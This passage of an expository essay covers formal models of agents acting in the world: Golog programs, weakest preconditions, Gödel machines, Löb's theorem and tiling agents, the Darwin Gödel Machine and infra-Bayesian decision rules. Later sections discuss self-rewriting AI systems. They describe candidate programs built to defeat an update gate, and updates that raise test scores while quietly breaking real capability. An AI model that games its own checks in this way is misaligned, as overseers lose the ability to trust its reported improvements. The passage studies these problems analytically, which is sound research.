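2. testBacteria, write(bacteria, no), write(lead, cannotTell).

These are the two possible orders in one shared world. The relation includes both and gives no probabilities, so this is nondeterminism in the strict sense. The relation omits the pair of answers from separate copies, "yes" and "no", because no legal sequence of actions contains both tests.

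Do records only successful finishes, which can hide a danger. Consider the program

testLead | (testBacteria; testLead).

The second branch can never finish, because its first test uses up the water. The program therefore has the same meaning as testLead alone, although a chemist who took the second branch would waste the bottle. A branch that loops forever would also add nothing to the relation.

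De Giacomo and colleagues add a step-by-step semantics, mainly so that several programs can run at once. It describes how one step leads from a situation and a remaining program to a new situation and a new remaining program. What counts as one step matters when programs run together. Suppose two chemists share the bottle, and each runs "Full?" followed by her own test. In ConGolog, the check "Full?" is a separate step, so both chemists can find the bottle full before either uses it, and the slower one then gets stuck at her test. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) uses a later variant in which a check and the action after it form a single step. Nothing can come between the two, so the slower chemist's check fails.

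### Planning everything first, or going one step at a time

*Offline* execution finds a complete sequence of actions before the agent performs any of them. The axioms must entail that the sequence is a legal run of the program. The amount of search depends on how much the program leaves open. *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) describes the two extremes: a fixed list of actions needs no search, while "until the goal holds, pick an action and do it" requires trying every possible sequence.

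Our water program has no offline execution of this kind. The axioms don't settle whether the water contains lead, so they can't prove whether write(lead, yes) or write(lead, no) is the legal next step after testLead. The chemist could instead prepare a tree of actions with a branch for each test result, but trees grow quickly, and planning takes time. As Rens (2010) points out in *A Belief-Desire-Intention Architecture with a Logic-Based Planner for Agents in Stochastic Domains*, the world may change so much while an agent prepares a complete plan that the plan is invalid by the time the agent starts to carry it out. For example, a colleague may knock over the bottle while the chemist is still planning how best to use the water.

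*Online* execution performs a step, observes the result and then chooses the next step. The chemist can look at the test result before she writes her answer, but she can't undo a step. If her program is

(testLead | testBacteria); KnowsWhetherLead?

and she picks a branch without thinking ahead, she may run the bacteria test and arrive at the final check with an empty bottle. An offline search would follow the bad branch on paper, see that it fails and try the other.

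In *IndiGolog*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues combine the two methods in a language for agents that sense and plan as they operate. Programs run one step at a time, but the programmer can mark a part for what the University of Toronto's page on the language calls a local lookahead. Within that part, the agent takes a step only after finding a way to complete the whole part. It makes sense to mark the part of the chemist's program that uses the bottle, because a mistake there is permanent. Writing up the results hardly needs lookahead, since she can always correct a sentence.

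### Knowing how to carry out a program

A lookahead can show that some successful run exists without showing the agent which one to follow. In an example from Lespérance and colleagues, there is a treasure behind one of two doors and a monster behind the other. The program

if TreasureBehindDoor1 then goThrough(Door1) else goThrough(Door2)

always leads to the treasure, but an agent who doesn't know where the treasure is can't follow it. She can follow it if the program begins with a look through a window in one of the doors.

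Lespérance and colleagues define knowing how with the help of a strategy σ, which settles every choice that the program leaves open. An agent can execute the program under σ if it finishes, and if at every point along the way she knows either that it has finished or which action comes next. This gives two kinds of knowing how:

- A *dumb* executor may pick any alternative at a choice point, so she knows how to carry out a program if she can execute it under every strategy that she is able to follow.
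- A *smart* executor thinks ahead, so she knows how if there is one strategy under which she knows she can execute it.

The order of the words matters in the second definition. Before any door is opened, the agent knows that some strategy leads to the treasure, because one does no matter which door hides it, but there is no particular strategy that she knows will lead there.

A dumb executor knows how to carry out the water program, provided she can see whether the bottle is full, because she always knows what to do next, whichever order she picks. Knowing how to carry out the program therefore doesn't determine which answers she gives. Lespérance and colleagues prove that once σ and the starting situation are fixed, a program has at most one final situation, so σ is a selection rule for this kind of nondeterminism. If a program tests for either lead or bacteria and then checks that she knows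 about the lead, it needs a smart executor, because the bacteria branch fails.

They define the ability to achieve a goal in a similar way, and here the problem of circular definitions returns. An agent is cutting down a tree that will fall after some number of chops, but she has no idea how many. She can look after each chop to see whether it has fallen. Clearly she can get the tree down. A natural definition would be that she *can* achieve a goal if

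she already knows that it holds, or there is an action after which she knows that she can achieve it.

Lespérance and colleagues prove that their own notion of ability satisfies this equation when every action is always possible, but so does the claim that everyone can always achieve everything. The least fixed point rules out that claim. It begins with the situations in which the agent knows that the tree is down, then repeatedly adds those from which a single action is sure to lead to a situation already included. Since the tree might need any number of chops, no single action is sure to do this from her starting situation, so that situation is never added. The least fixed point therefore leaves out an ability she really has, whereas for considered judgment it had the advantage of leaving out answers that only supported themselves. Lespérance and colleagues instead count her as able to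 reach a goal if there is a rule for choosing actions that she knows will lead to it, and she always knows which action the rule selects next. They leave open whether some other natural equation has this notion of ability as its least solution.

Their definitions also yield a universal program for any goal φ:

while she doesn't know that φ, pick an action and do it.

An agent can achieve φ exactly when she knows how to carry out this program as a smart executor. This makes planning trivial on paper. For the question about lead, the program is "keep doing things until you know the answer", which is a correct specification but doesn't help a chemist decide what to do first. Defining the right answer as whatever reflection would produce is similarly unhelpful as an instruction, though that isn't an objection to it as a definition.

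### Choices for and against the agent

In the original Golog, the agent makes all the open choices. Do treats these choices as angelic, meaning that a program counts as able to finish if at least one run finishes. Banihashemi and colleagues add choices made by the environment, and the agent has to cope with any of them. They split every action into what the agent does and how the environment reacts. For example, drive(o, d, r) stands for driving from o to d with reaction r, which is either a flat tyre or no flat tyre.

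In their example, a driver can reach her destination in two legs, stopping at a place without a spare tyre, or in four legs with a spare at every stop. The short route is a *weak plan*, which works if the environment cooperates, while the long route is part of a *strong plan*, which works whatever the environment does. If we add to their example that a tyre goes flat on one leg in ten, the short route succeeds with probability 0.9, because only a flat on the first leg strands her. Whether guaranteed arrival is worth the longer route is a separate question about choice under uncertainty.

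Edsger Dijkstra's *weakest preconditions* give a way to calculate what a program guarantees. The weakest precondition wp(δ, Q) holds in exactly those starting states from which δ is certain to finish with Q true. We work backwards from the end:

wp(δ₁; δ₂, Q) = wp(δ₁, wp(δ₂, Q)).

If the environment makes the choice between δ₁ and δ₂, both have to work:

wp(δ₁ | δ₂, Q) = wp(δ₁, Q) ∧ wp(δ₂, Q).

Dijkstra's choices were all of this demonic kind. Later versions of the theory add angelic choices, for which "∧" becomes "∨". From the driver's starting point, the precondition is false for the short route and true for the long one. Since "false or true" is true, she has a guarantee if she chooses the route herself, but not if a dispatcher who may want her to fail chooses it.

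An angel's choice can depend on the full state of the world, including parts that most agents can't observe. At the two doors, the angelic calculation gives "the treasure is behind door 1 or behind door 2", which is always true, so the agent appears guaranteed to find the treasure even though she can't see behind the doors. To describe a real agent, we have to require that she make the same choice in all situations she can't tell apart, as the definition of smart knowing how does.

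Weakest preconditions also define precisely when one program is an acceptable replacement for another. A program δ′ *refines* δ if wp(δ, Q) implies wp(δ′, Q) for every Q, so δ′ keeps every guarantee of δ. If our laboratory's program leaves the order of tests to demonic choice, then "lead first" and "bacteria first" both refine it. This lets programmers begin with a loose description and settle the details later. It is awkward for anyone who wants to define the right answer, because two correct refinements can give different answers and the theory gives no way to choose between them. Refinement also preserves only what holds in every run. For example, "the water might be tested for bacteria" is true of the loose program but false of "lead first".

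Banihashemi and colleagues study how to refine a coarse description of the world into a detailed one. For example, "test the water" is a single action in the coarse description, but in the detailed one it is a program that measures out the water, adds a reagent and reads off a colour. They prove that if the two descriptions are suitably matched and the agent can always complete each coarse action, a strong plan at the coarse level has a refinement that is a strong plan at the detailed level. The second condition matters because a flask might break halfway through the test, leaving the chemist with neither water nor result. If the coarse description does not include that outcome, a strong coarse plan does not guarantee that she will reach her goal.

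### Letting a computer find the strategy

Checking such guarantees by hand is slow, and the early proofs about Golog programs were all manual. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2024) presents an automated method. It takes a Golog program and a goal about the whole run, such as that a robot eventually serves every customer who orders coffee, and searches for a policy that completes the program and meets the goal whatever the environment does. The environment needn't take turns with the agent, so several customers may order before the robot can respond. The policy returns a set of permitted actions, which must include everything the environment could do next, so the robot can't succeed by forbidding orders. Hofmann and Claßen assume that the environment eventually stops acting.

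In general, no algorithm can decide whether such a policy exists. Three restrictions make the problem decidable:

1. The conditions in the program and its axioms come from a fragment of logic with two variables and the ability to count.
2. The facts that determine which objects an action affects don't depend on one another in a circle.
3. The program names each of its actions explicitly, without picking an arbitrary object along the way.

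Claßen and Benjamin Zarrieß had shown earlier that dropping any one of these makes even the simpler problem of checking a given program undecidable. With all three, Hofmann and Claßen can sort the infinitely many possible worlds into finitely many types and turn the task into a finite game between agent and environment. But their policies take the world as an input, along with the history and the remaining program, so a policy may send the treasure hunter through the correct door before she has looked through the window.

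*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) uses a similar division between agent and environment. The current state, the agent's action and the environment's reaction determine the next state. Actions and reactions that break the rules lead to separate error states, so it is always clear whether the agent or the environment broke them.

Laboratory equipment and vehicles also move continuously, and *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) deals with games that combine such movement with discrete decisions. Proving that the player called Angel can win shows that a winning policy exists, but an engineer building a controller needs the policy itself. The user describes the desired solution informally, and the paper's tool, which uses large language models, produces a formal policy and verifies that it never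 loses or gets stuck. The policy gives each remaining part of the game a condition that must be true when that part begins. Angel may make any choice that meets the next part's condition, so the policy can leave several safe choices open. The proof covers only the game as the user wrote it, so the verified policy can still fail if the game omits a physical detail such as a crack in the bottle.

### The argument that nobody can write down

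In all these systems, the world becomes predictable once we list everything that the result depends on. The function do(a, s) returns one situation for each action and starting situation. Adding the strategy σ settles the agent's choices, and adding the reactions e₁, e₂ and so on settles the environment's. For a program that finishes, the outcome is then a function again:

outcome = F(s, σ, e₁, e₂, …).

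This extends the map g, which took the chemist's question and the state of the bottle and returned an answer and a new state. The function is useful for proofs, but we could also use the same full bottle as input for two different tests, which would give us separate copies of the bottle. To describe one shared world, we can use each state as input only once. The programming language Clean enforces this with types that stop a program from using an old version of the world after producing a new one.

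More seriously, the agent seldom knows s. The chemist starts with four possible situations. If she tests for lead first, F gives "yes, cannot tell" for two of them and "no, cannot tell" for the other two. She can work out this list in advance, but she has to open the bottle to find out which entry applies. The environment's reactions are even harder to know, because they haven't happened yet.

She also could not solve the problem by writing down the full state of the laboratory before she begins. A notebook that holds n bits has 2ⁿ possible contents. If the rest of the laboratory has more than 2ⁿ possible states, at least two of them must have the same description in the notebook. The notebook is also part of the laboratory, so writing in it changes the state she is trying to record.

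Christiano's definition of considered judgment avoids this problem by pointing to s instead of describing it. The phrase "the same few days again" picks out a starting state without requiring anyone to know its contents. This helps define the function but doesn't reveal its value.

### Machines that wait for the world

The mathematical theory of computation allowed for outside influence from the beginning. In 1936, Turing described choice machines, which pause for an operator to make a choice. He then concentrated on automatic machines, which run on their own. He noted that when the choices are steps in a formal proof, an automatic machine can replace the operator by trying every possible series of choices. If each choice is 0 or 1, putting a 1 in front of the series turns it into a binary number, so the choices 1, 0, 1 become 1101, or 13. The machine goes through 1, 2, 3 and so on, and tries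 the corresponding series each time.

This works for proofs because a failed attempt wastes only time. The chemist can't search this way with the real bottle, since the first series that includes a test uses up the water for all the others.

In the late 1990s, Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin proposed the *persistent Turing machine* as a model of programs that keep interacting with their surroundings. It is a Turing machine that receives one input after another and keeps the contents of its working memory in between. A telephone answering machine is a simple example. Its response to "play" depends on the messages it has recorded, so it isn't a function of the current input. It is a function of the input and the memory together:

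(input, memory) → (output, new memory).

This is the form of g again, with the machine's memory in the place of the bottle.

Wegner argued that interaction is more powerful than algorithms. An ordinary algorithm receives all its input before it starts, but an interactive program's later inputs can depend on its earlier outputs, so nobody could have supplied them in advance. Critics, including Michael Prasse and Peter Rittgen, replied that this does not undermine the standard account of computability, which concerns functions from finite inputs to outputs. Each round of a persistent Turing machine computes such a function. An ordinary Turing machine can also replay the whole interaction from a log of all inputs so far and produce the next output.

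The critics are right about which functions are computable, and Wegner is right that a list of functions from inputs to outputs is a poor description of what an answering machine does. A deterministic persistent machine is in effect a computable policy, because it maps each history of inputs to the next output. If it does something that no algorithm could do alone, the extra information came from outside. For example, a machine connected to a halting oracle can report which programs stop because the oracle supplies the answers. The chemist's program is also an ordinary computation that uses outside information. A computer that has her log, including the line "lead test: positive", can reproduce her answer, but it could not work out what was in the bottle without the log.

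## Machines that rewrite themselves

While the chemist's Golog program runs, the laboratory changes but the program does not. But a program that can edit files can also edit the file that contains it. Christiano's person could pass on a tool only as a written answer, whereas the tool this kind of agent passes on is its own successor, which takes over the work and may later write another. A specification of such an agent has to cover every program it might turn into.

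### A proof before every rewrite

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that may rewrite any part of its software, but only after it proves that the rewrite is useful. Its hardware runs for T steps, and its state s, which includes the whole memory, changes by a fixed rule:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1)).

Env is the state of the environment, which can depend on the machine's earlier outputs. The goal is to maximise a utility u, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until step T. Proof search uses up some of those steps, leaving fewer for other work.

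The initial program has two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a standard learning algorithm, which deals with the environment and needn't be very good. The other part searches for proofs, starting from axioms about

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the state;
- rewards, and the costs of computing and acting;
- how the environment may respond to outputs;
- arithmetic and probability;
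- the initial state, including the initial program itself;
- the utility function.

A program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own code.

The searcher writes a candidate program called *switchprog*, which can replace all the software, including the searcher. It then tries to prove a *target theorem*:

u(switch to switchprog at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).

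Finding and checking a proof takes time, so the theorem is about a future moment, t₁. If the proof is ready before t₁, the machine waits until t₁ and then hands control to switchprog.

The searcher tests programs that generate proofs instead of listing all proofs by length. Each program w has a probability P(w), which is lower for longer programs. In phase i, the searcher runs every w with P(w) of at least 2^(−i), for up to 2^i · P(w) steps. A program with probability 1/8 therefore gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. If some w finds a proof quickly, the whole search takes longer than running w alone by at most a constant factor. That factor can be enormous, but the machine may later prove that a faster searcher is worth installing.

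Proofs can also use observations. One instruction turns the current contents of part of the memory into a theorem with a time label, such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555". Because the memory also contains the pointers the instruction uses for reading, reading can change the contents being read. The instruction checks for this first and does nothing if reading would disturb the result.

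### Optimal according to the axioms

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. If the machine makes a rewrite because it has proved the target theorem, switching now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different rewrite later. This follows because the old program keeps searching if the machine doesn't switch, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes all the rewrites that program might find.

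Suppose, as an illustration, that 1,000 steps remain and the current program earns 1 unit of reward per step. A rewrite takes 10 steps to install, during which it earns nothing, and then earns 2 per step, for a total of 990 × 2 = 1,980. But it deletes the searcher. If the searcher needed only 100 more steps to find a rewrite that also takes 10 steps to install but earns 3 per step, waiting would earn 100 + 890 × 3 = 2,770. The target theorem is then false for the first rewrite, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it.

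Consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose a Gödel machine writes the newspaper's bank forecasts, and one axiom states that the bank fails with probability 0.2. The axiom is true while the initial program runs, because that program's forecasts stay below one half. The machine then proves that a rewrite with more alarming forecasts would sell more papers and wouldn't affect the bank. The proof is valid, but the new forecasts cause a panic, and the bank now fails with probability 0.95.

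To prevent this, the axiom has to describe the response to every possible forecast. Schmidhuber's formalism allows this, but the designers then have to know how the world would respond to untried outputs from programs that haven't been written yet. They could assume less, for example only that the environment follows some unknown computable probability distribution. Weaker axioms are more likely to be true but support fewer proofs. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, and that in some environments it will never prove a target theorem.

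*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that agents of this kind must assume prior probabilities for their observations and the reliability of their memory. These priors are arbitrary, so proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This objection is strong against the proof about the bank, but weaker against a proof that a new sorting routine gives the same results in half the time, because that proof depends on the hardware axioms and not on the depositors.

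### Why an agent can't prove that its successor's proofs are right

Suppose agent A performs an action only if a formal system T proves that the action is safe. A considers building a faster agent B that follows the same rule, using the same T. A can't work out in advance everything B will do, and if it could, it would hardly need B. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's "Vingean Principle" that an account of trust must allow for this limit on prediction. A therefore has to reason in general terms about any action b: "B will do b only if T proves that b is safe, so if B does b, b is safe."

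For this, T has to prove the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for every action b. Löb's theorem makes this impossible for any useful T. It holds for any consistent system that includes enough arithmetic to talk about its own proofs:

if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

If T could prove the statement A needs for every b, T would also prove that every b is safe, including drinking the solvent.

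The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Write □P for "T proves P", and assume that T proves □P → P.

1. Construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P".
2. Suppose that T proves L. T can check that proof, so it also proves that it proves L. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of P. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □P.
3. From this and the assumption, T proves □L → P.
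4. But □L → P is just what L means, so T has proved L.
5. T can check that it has proved L, so it proves □L. By step 3, it proves P.

None of this shows that B is dangerous. T may prove only true statements, and people outside the system may have good reason to think so. A can also approve a successor without trusting T in general, for instance one that does the same calculations faster. Similarly, a Gödel machine may be able to prove that a subroutine should run at twice the speed. But if a rewrite is beneficial only through further rewrites that later versions will make based on proofs they have found, the machine needs some reason to trust those proofs.

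*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for agents with limited time and memory, so limiting the length of proofs doesn't avoid the problem by itself. The problem also arises in logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) considers agents that know whatever their logic proves, know what follows from their knowledge, and, when they know something, know that they know it. These are the properties of T that the proof above uses. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once self-referring sentences are available. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency and still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

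### Successors with a different system

The simplest remedy is to give each agent a stronger formal system than its successor. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉. But each generation reasons from weaker assumptions than the one before, and the tenth successor, which uses T₀, can't approve another. Someone therefore has to choose a starting number, which limits how many successors there can be.

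Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call agents *tiling* if they approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to their work, describes two of their constructions that avoid a gradual loss of deductive power from one agent to the next. Each construction gives an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and all have at least a fixed amount of deductive power.

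The following sketch gives an endless line of agents, each of which trusts the next. Let ZFC be the standard axioms of set theory, and let G(n) state that none of the first n possible proofs in ZFC ends in a contradiction. The nth agent uses ordinary arithmetic plus one assumption: if G(n), then whatever the next agent's system proves is true. G(n) is a finite check, so the nth agent can carry it out and then trust its successor. If ZFC is consistent, every check succeeds and the line never ends. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because each agent trusts the next agent's system and not its own. One drawback is that no agent in the line can prove that all the checks will succeed. Another is that each agent's trust depends on a fact about set theory unrelated to its work.

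The 2013 reply suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to decide whether to accept particular conclusions, which the reply's methods can handle, instead of giving the second agent general permission to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The machine could become better at finding proofs, but its old code would still control what it does with them.

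### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't show that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors. In the same year, Christiano, Yudkowsky and others proposed a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The system can determine its own probabilities to within any margin but not exactly, much as a machine with a reflective oracle can approach its own output probability but can't confirm it.

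*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities can be thought of as prices. A share in "the billionth digit of π is 7" pays one dollar if the statement is true, and its price might start at ten cents. Classical arguments for the laws of probability require that a reasoner never accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Demski and colleagues explain that this is too much to ask of a reasoner that hasn't yet worked out what follows from its beliefs. Logical induction requires only that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

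A kind of self-trust follows from this. If the reasoner considers only the cases in which its future price for P will be above 0.8, its present price for P in those cases should also be at least about 0.8. If it stayed at 0.5, a trader could keep buying P under that condition and make money. This resembles what agent A needed, a way to get from "my successor will be confident" to "I should be confident". But it holds only approximately and in the long run, since early prices can be almost anything, and it concerns beliefs rather than actions.

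In their results about actions, Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents use Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. For every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies have equal utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles every future choice in advance never has to trust anyone.

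The other version chooses one action at a time, which can keep it from the best outcome. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button twice and doesn't remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets 10 dollars for two green presses, 5 dollars for two red ones and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the other press is red with probability above 2/3, pressing red has the higher expected value. Pressing green both times would still earn more, so the agent would have a reason to rewrite itself.

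Demski and colleagues prove that the agent has no such reason under five assumptions. The agent knows that its later choices will follow the same decision theory, but not what they will be. One assumption excludes coordination problems like the one with the buttons, and another allows each self-modification to change only a single response. The most demanding assumption is that the agent never underestimates the value of its future best choice, even though it doesn't know which choice that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Understanding Trust* calls its results mathematical sketches. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction didn't produce a tiling theorem.

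*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of notes on this proof, allows the agent's estimate to be slightly wrong. With an error of ε, the proof shows only that no self-modification looks better by more than ε. For the agent to become stable, the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all available self-modifications at once. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It argues that a self-improving system needs an accurate model of how it processes inputs, makes errors and responds to changes in itself.

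### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, test changes by experiment instead of requiring a proof that they are beneficial. They consider such a proof impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding agent in one setup and hinder it in another.

Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the program. In each of 80 rounds, the system does the following:

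1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores make an agent more likely to be picked, and having many working children makes it less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

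The design assumes that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a coding task here.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view selected lines of a file and replace specific text, instead of always viewing or replacing the whole file. They had also learned to make several attempts and pick the best. These changes also helped with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot made only a small gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

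Both self-improvement and the archive mattered. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvements harder. In the SWE-bench run, two of the changes that led to the best agent, in rounds 4 and 56, lowered the score. A rule that accepted only higher scores would have ended that line of agents. A Gödel machine could in principle have allowed both changes, because its target theorem counts the value of later rewrites, which a test score leaves out.

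Zhang and colleagues report that a run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and is expensive, and that its best agent fell short of the best closed-source systems. The agents can't change how the system picks parents or maintains the archive. Some children lose the ability to edit code, and the system discards them. Selection inflated the best Polyglot agent's score, which was 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The tests cover only coding, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the loop could amplify bad behaviour over many generations if a benchmark omits safety. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran in isolated environments with time limits.

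Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. But SWE-bench is so widely used that they think it was probably in the language models' training data. They consider this less likely for Polyglot, which fewer people use. If the models had already seen the problems, the absolute scores would be more doubtful than the improvement, since the original and evolved agents used the same model and faced the same tests.

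Later systems have changed what is measured and what the agent may edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's *clade* (the agent and its descendants). This addresses the problem that useful changes can lower the score at first. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while working on a software problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

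### What a test can specify

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study *gates*, programs that decide whether to accept an update. A gate is *sound* if it accepts only real improvements and *complete* if it accepts all of them. They prove that no gate that always finishes can be both, even for a very simple measure of quality under which a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise.

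Suppose the current program scores 0. The new candidate runs the gate on itself, then outputs a score of 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that isn't an improvement or rejects one that is. Randomizing the gate's answers doesn't help, although it worked for the contrary chemist's oracle. If a gate flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time, we can calculate its probability of accepting each candidate and use that to build a gate that is never wrong, which is impossible. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find but doesn't remove it. A gate that demands proofs can be sound, meaning that it accepts only real improvements, but it misses infinitely many of them.

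Both guarantees are possible if we change what counts as an improvement. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the number of candidates is limited. The gate can then run each candidate for T steps and compare the results. The contrary candidate no longer prevents both guarantees from holding, because it has to run the gate, which takes more than T steps, so it always scores 0.

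When tests replace proofs, the specification therefore becomes "the successor scores higher on these tasks, within these limits". This is exact, and anyone with enough computing power can check it, but it doesn't mean the successor is better in any other way. The Darwin Gödel Machine satisfies an even weaker specification, since its archive accepts children that score lower than their parents. Its rules, tasks and language model determine how likely each possible archive is, but not a single correct successor.

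The tests also have to start from the same conditions. We can give every coding agent a fresh copy of the same software project, but two candidate programs for the chemist can't both use the real bottle. Testing them in a simulation would again require assumptions about the environment. Moser and colleagues show that their method extends to such agents if there are finitely many actions and observations, the agent's computation per step is limited, and the rewards and the probabilities of each response are computable fractions.

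Repeated updates can make a program worse even when every test is accurate. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but exceeds the time limit on all of them, so its test score is 0. Each update makes one task fast enough and breaks another. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, but the program can now solve only five of the ten tasks, even with unlimited time. The gate measured the test score correctly each time. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They don't know how quickly such losses could grow if the program that proposes updates adapts to the schedule of the longer tests. Their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, but the person might not notice the broken tasks either.

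## Guarantees over a set of possible worlds

A gate can test a successor only under conditions that somebody thought to set up, but the successor may end up working in a world that nobody described. In their theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel leave part of the world unspecified and look for a policy that does well however that part turns out. This applies the demonic standard for nondeterministic programs to expected rewards.

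### Worlds too big for any hypothesis

Each hypothesis in a Bayesian agent's prior completely describes how the world responds to the agent's actions. If one of these descriptions is true, the prior has a grain of truth, and learning theorists call the setting *realizable*.

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy argue that an agent in the real world can't count on having a full description of the world among its hypotheses. Working out what a hypothesis predicts takes computation, so the agent can use only hypotheses that take less computation to run than it does. A full description of the world isn't one of these, because the world contains the agent and perhaps other, more complex agents. Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls this limit *irreflexivity*. If an agent called Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have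 a perfect model of Omega, because that model would include a perfect model of Bob. Machines with a reflective oracle don't have this limit, but no real computer can act as such an oracle.

On AXRP, Kosoy called the result a "dogmatic belief". All of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses are computationally simple, so the agent is certain that the world is too.

A false prior can be good enough in some worlds and fail in others. In one of Gelb's examples, an agent assumes it is watching a biased coin and estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). If the coin strictly alternates, the estimate settles at 1/2, which is the best a biased-coin model can do. But suppose the coin shows 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After seven flips the agent gives heads a probability of 6/9, and the next eight flips are all tails. After fifteen flips it gives tails a probability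 of 11/17, and the next sixteen are all heads. The agent keeps favoring the wrong side at the start of each run, and each time it takes longer to recover.

### A set in place of one distribution

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, the hypothesis "every other bit is 0" is the set of all distributions in which that holds, whatever they imply about the remaining bits. The agent has no probabilities for the members of the set. It values a policy π by its worst expected result:

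V(π) = min over μ in H of E(U | μ, π),

where H is the set and U is the agent's utility. It then takes the policy with the highest V.

Suppose a farmer can plant a crop that needs a lot of water (policy A) or one that tolerates drought (policy B), but doesn't know whether the year will be wet or dry.

| Policy | Wet year | Dry year | Average with an even prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
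| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

She plants the thirsty crop if she uses an even prior, and the hardy one if she uses the worst-case rule. The year remains nondeterministic, but each policy has a definite numerical value.

The set can also represent partial knowledge. If she knows that the chance of a wet year is at least c, policy A guarantees an expected value of 10c, so she prefers it if c is above 0.4. We can assume the set is convex, because adding mixtures of its members doesn't change the worst expected value. A closed convex set of probability distributions is called a *credal set*.

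Gelb uses a bet to show what the set is for. Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A player can bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong, or refuse to bet. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet doesn't affect the true answer. He thinks each bet is worth 5 cents on average, so he accepts. But Omega predicts his bets well and, whenever it can, asks a question that he will get wrong. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his real average is

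0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 dollars.

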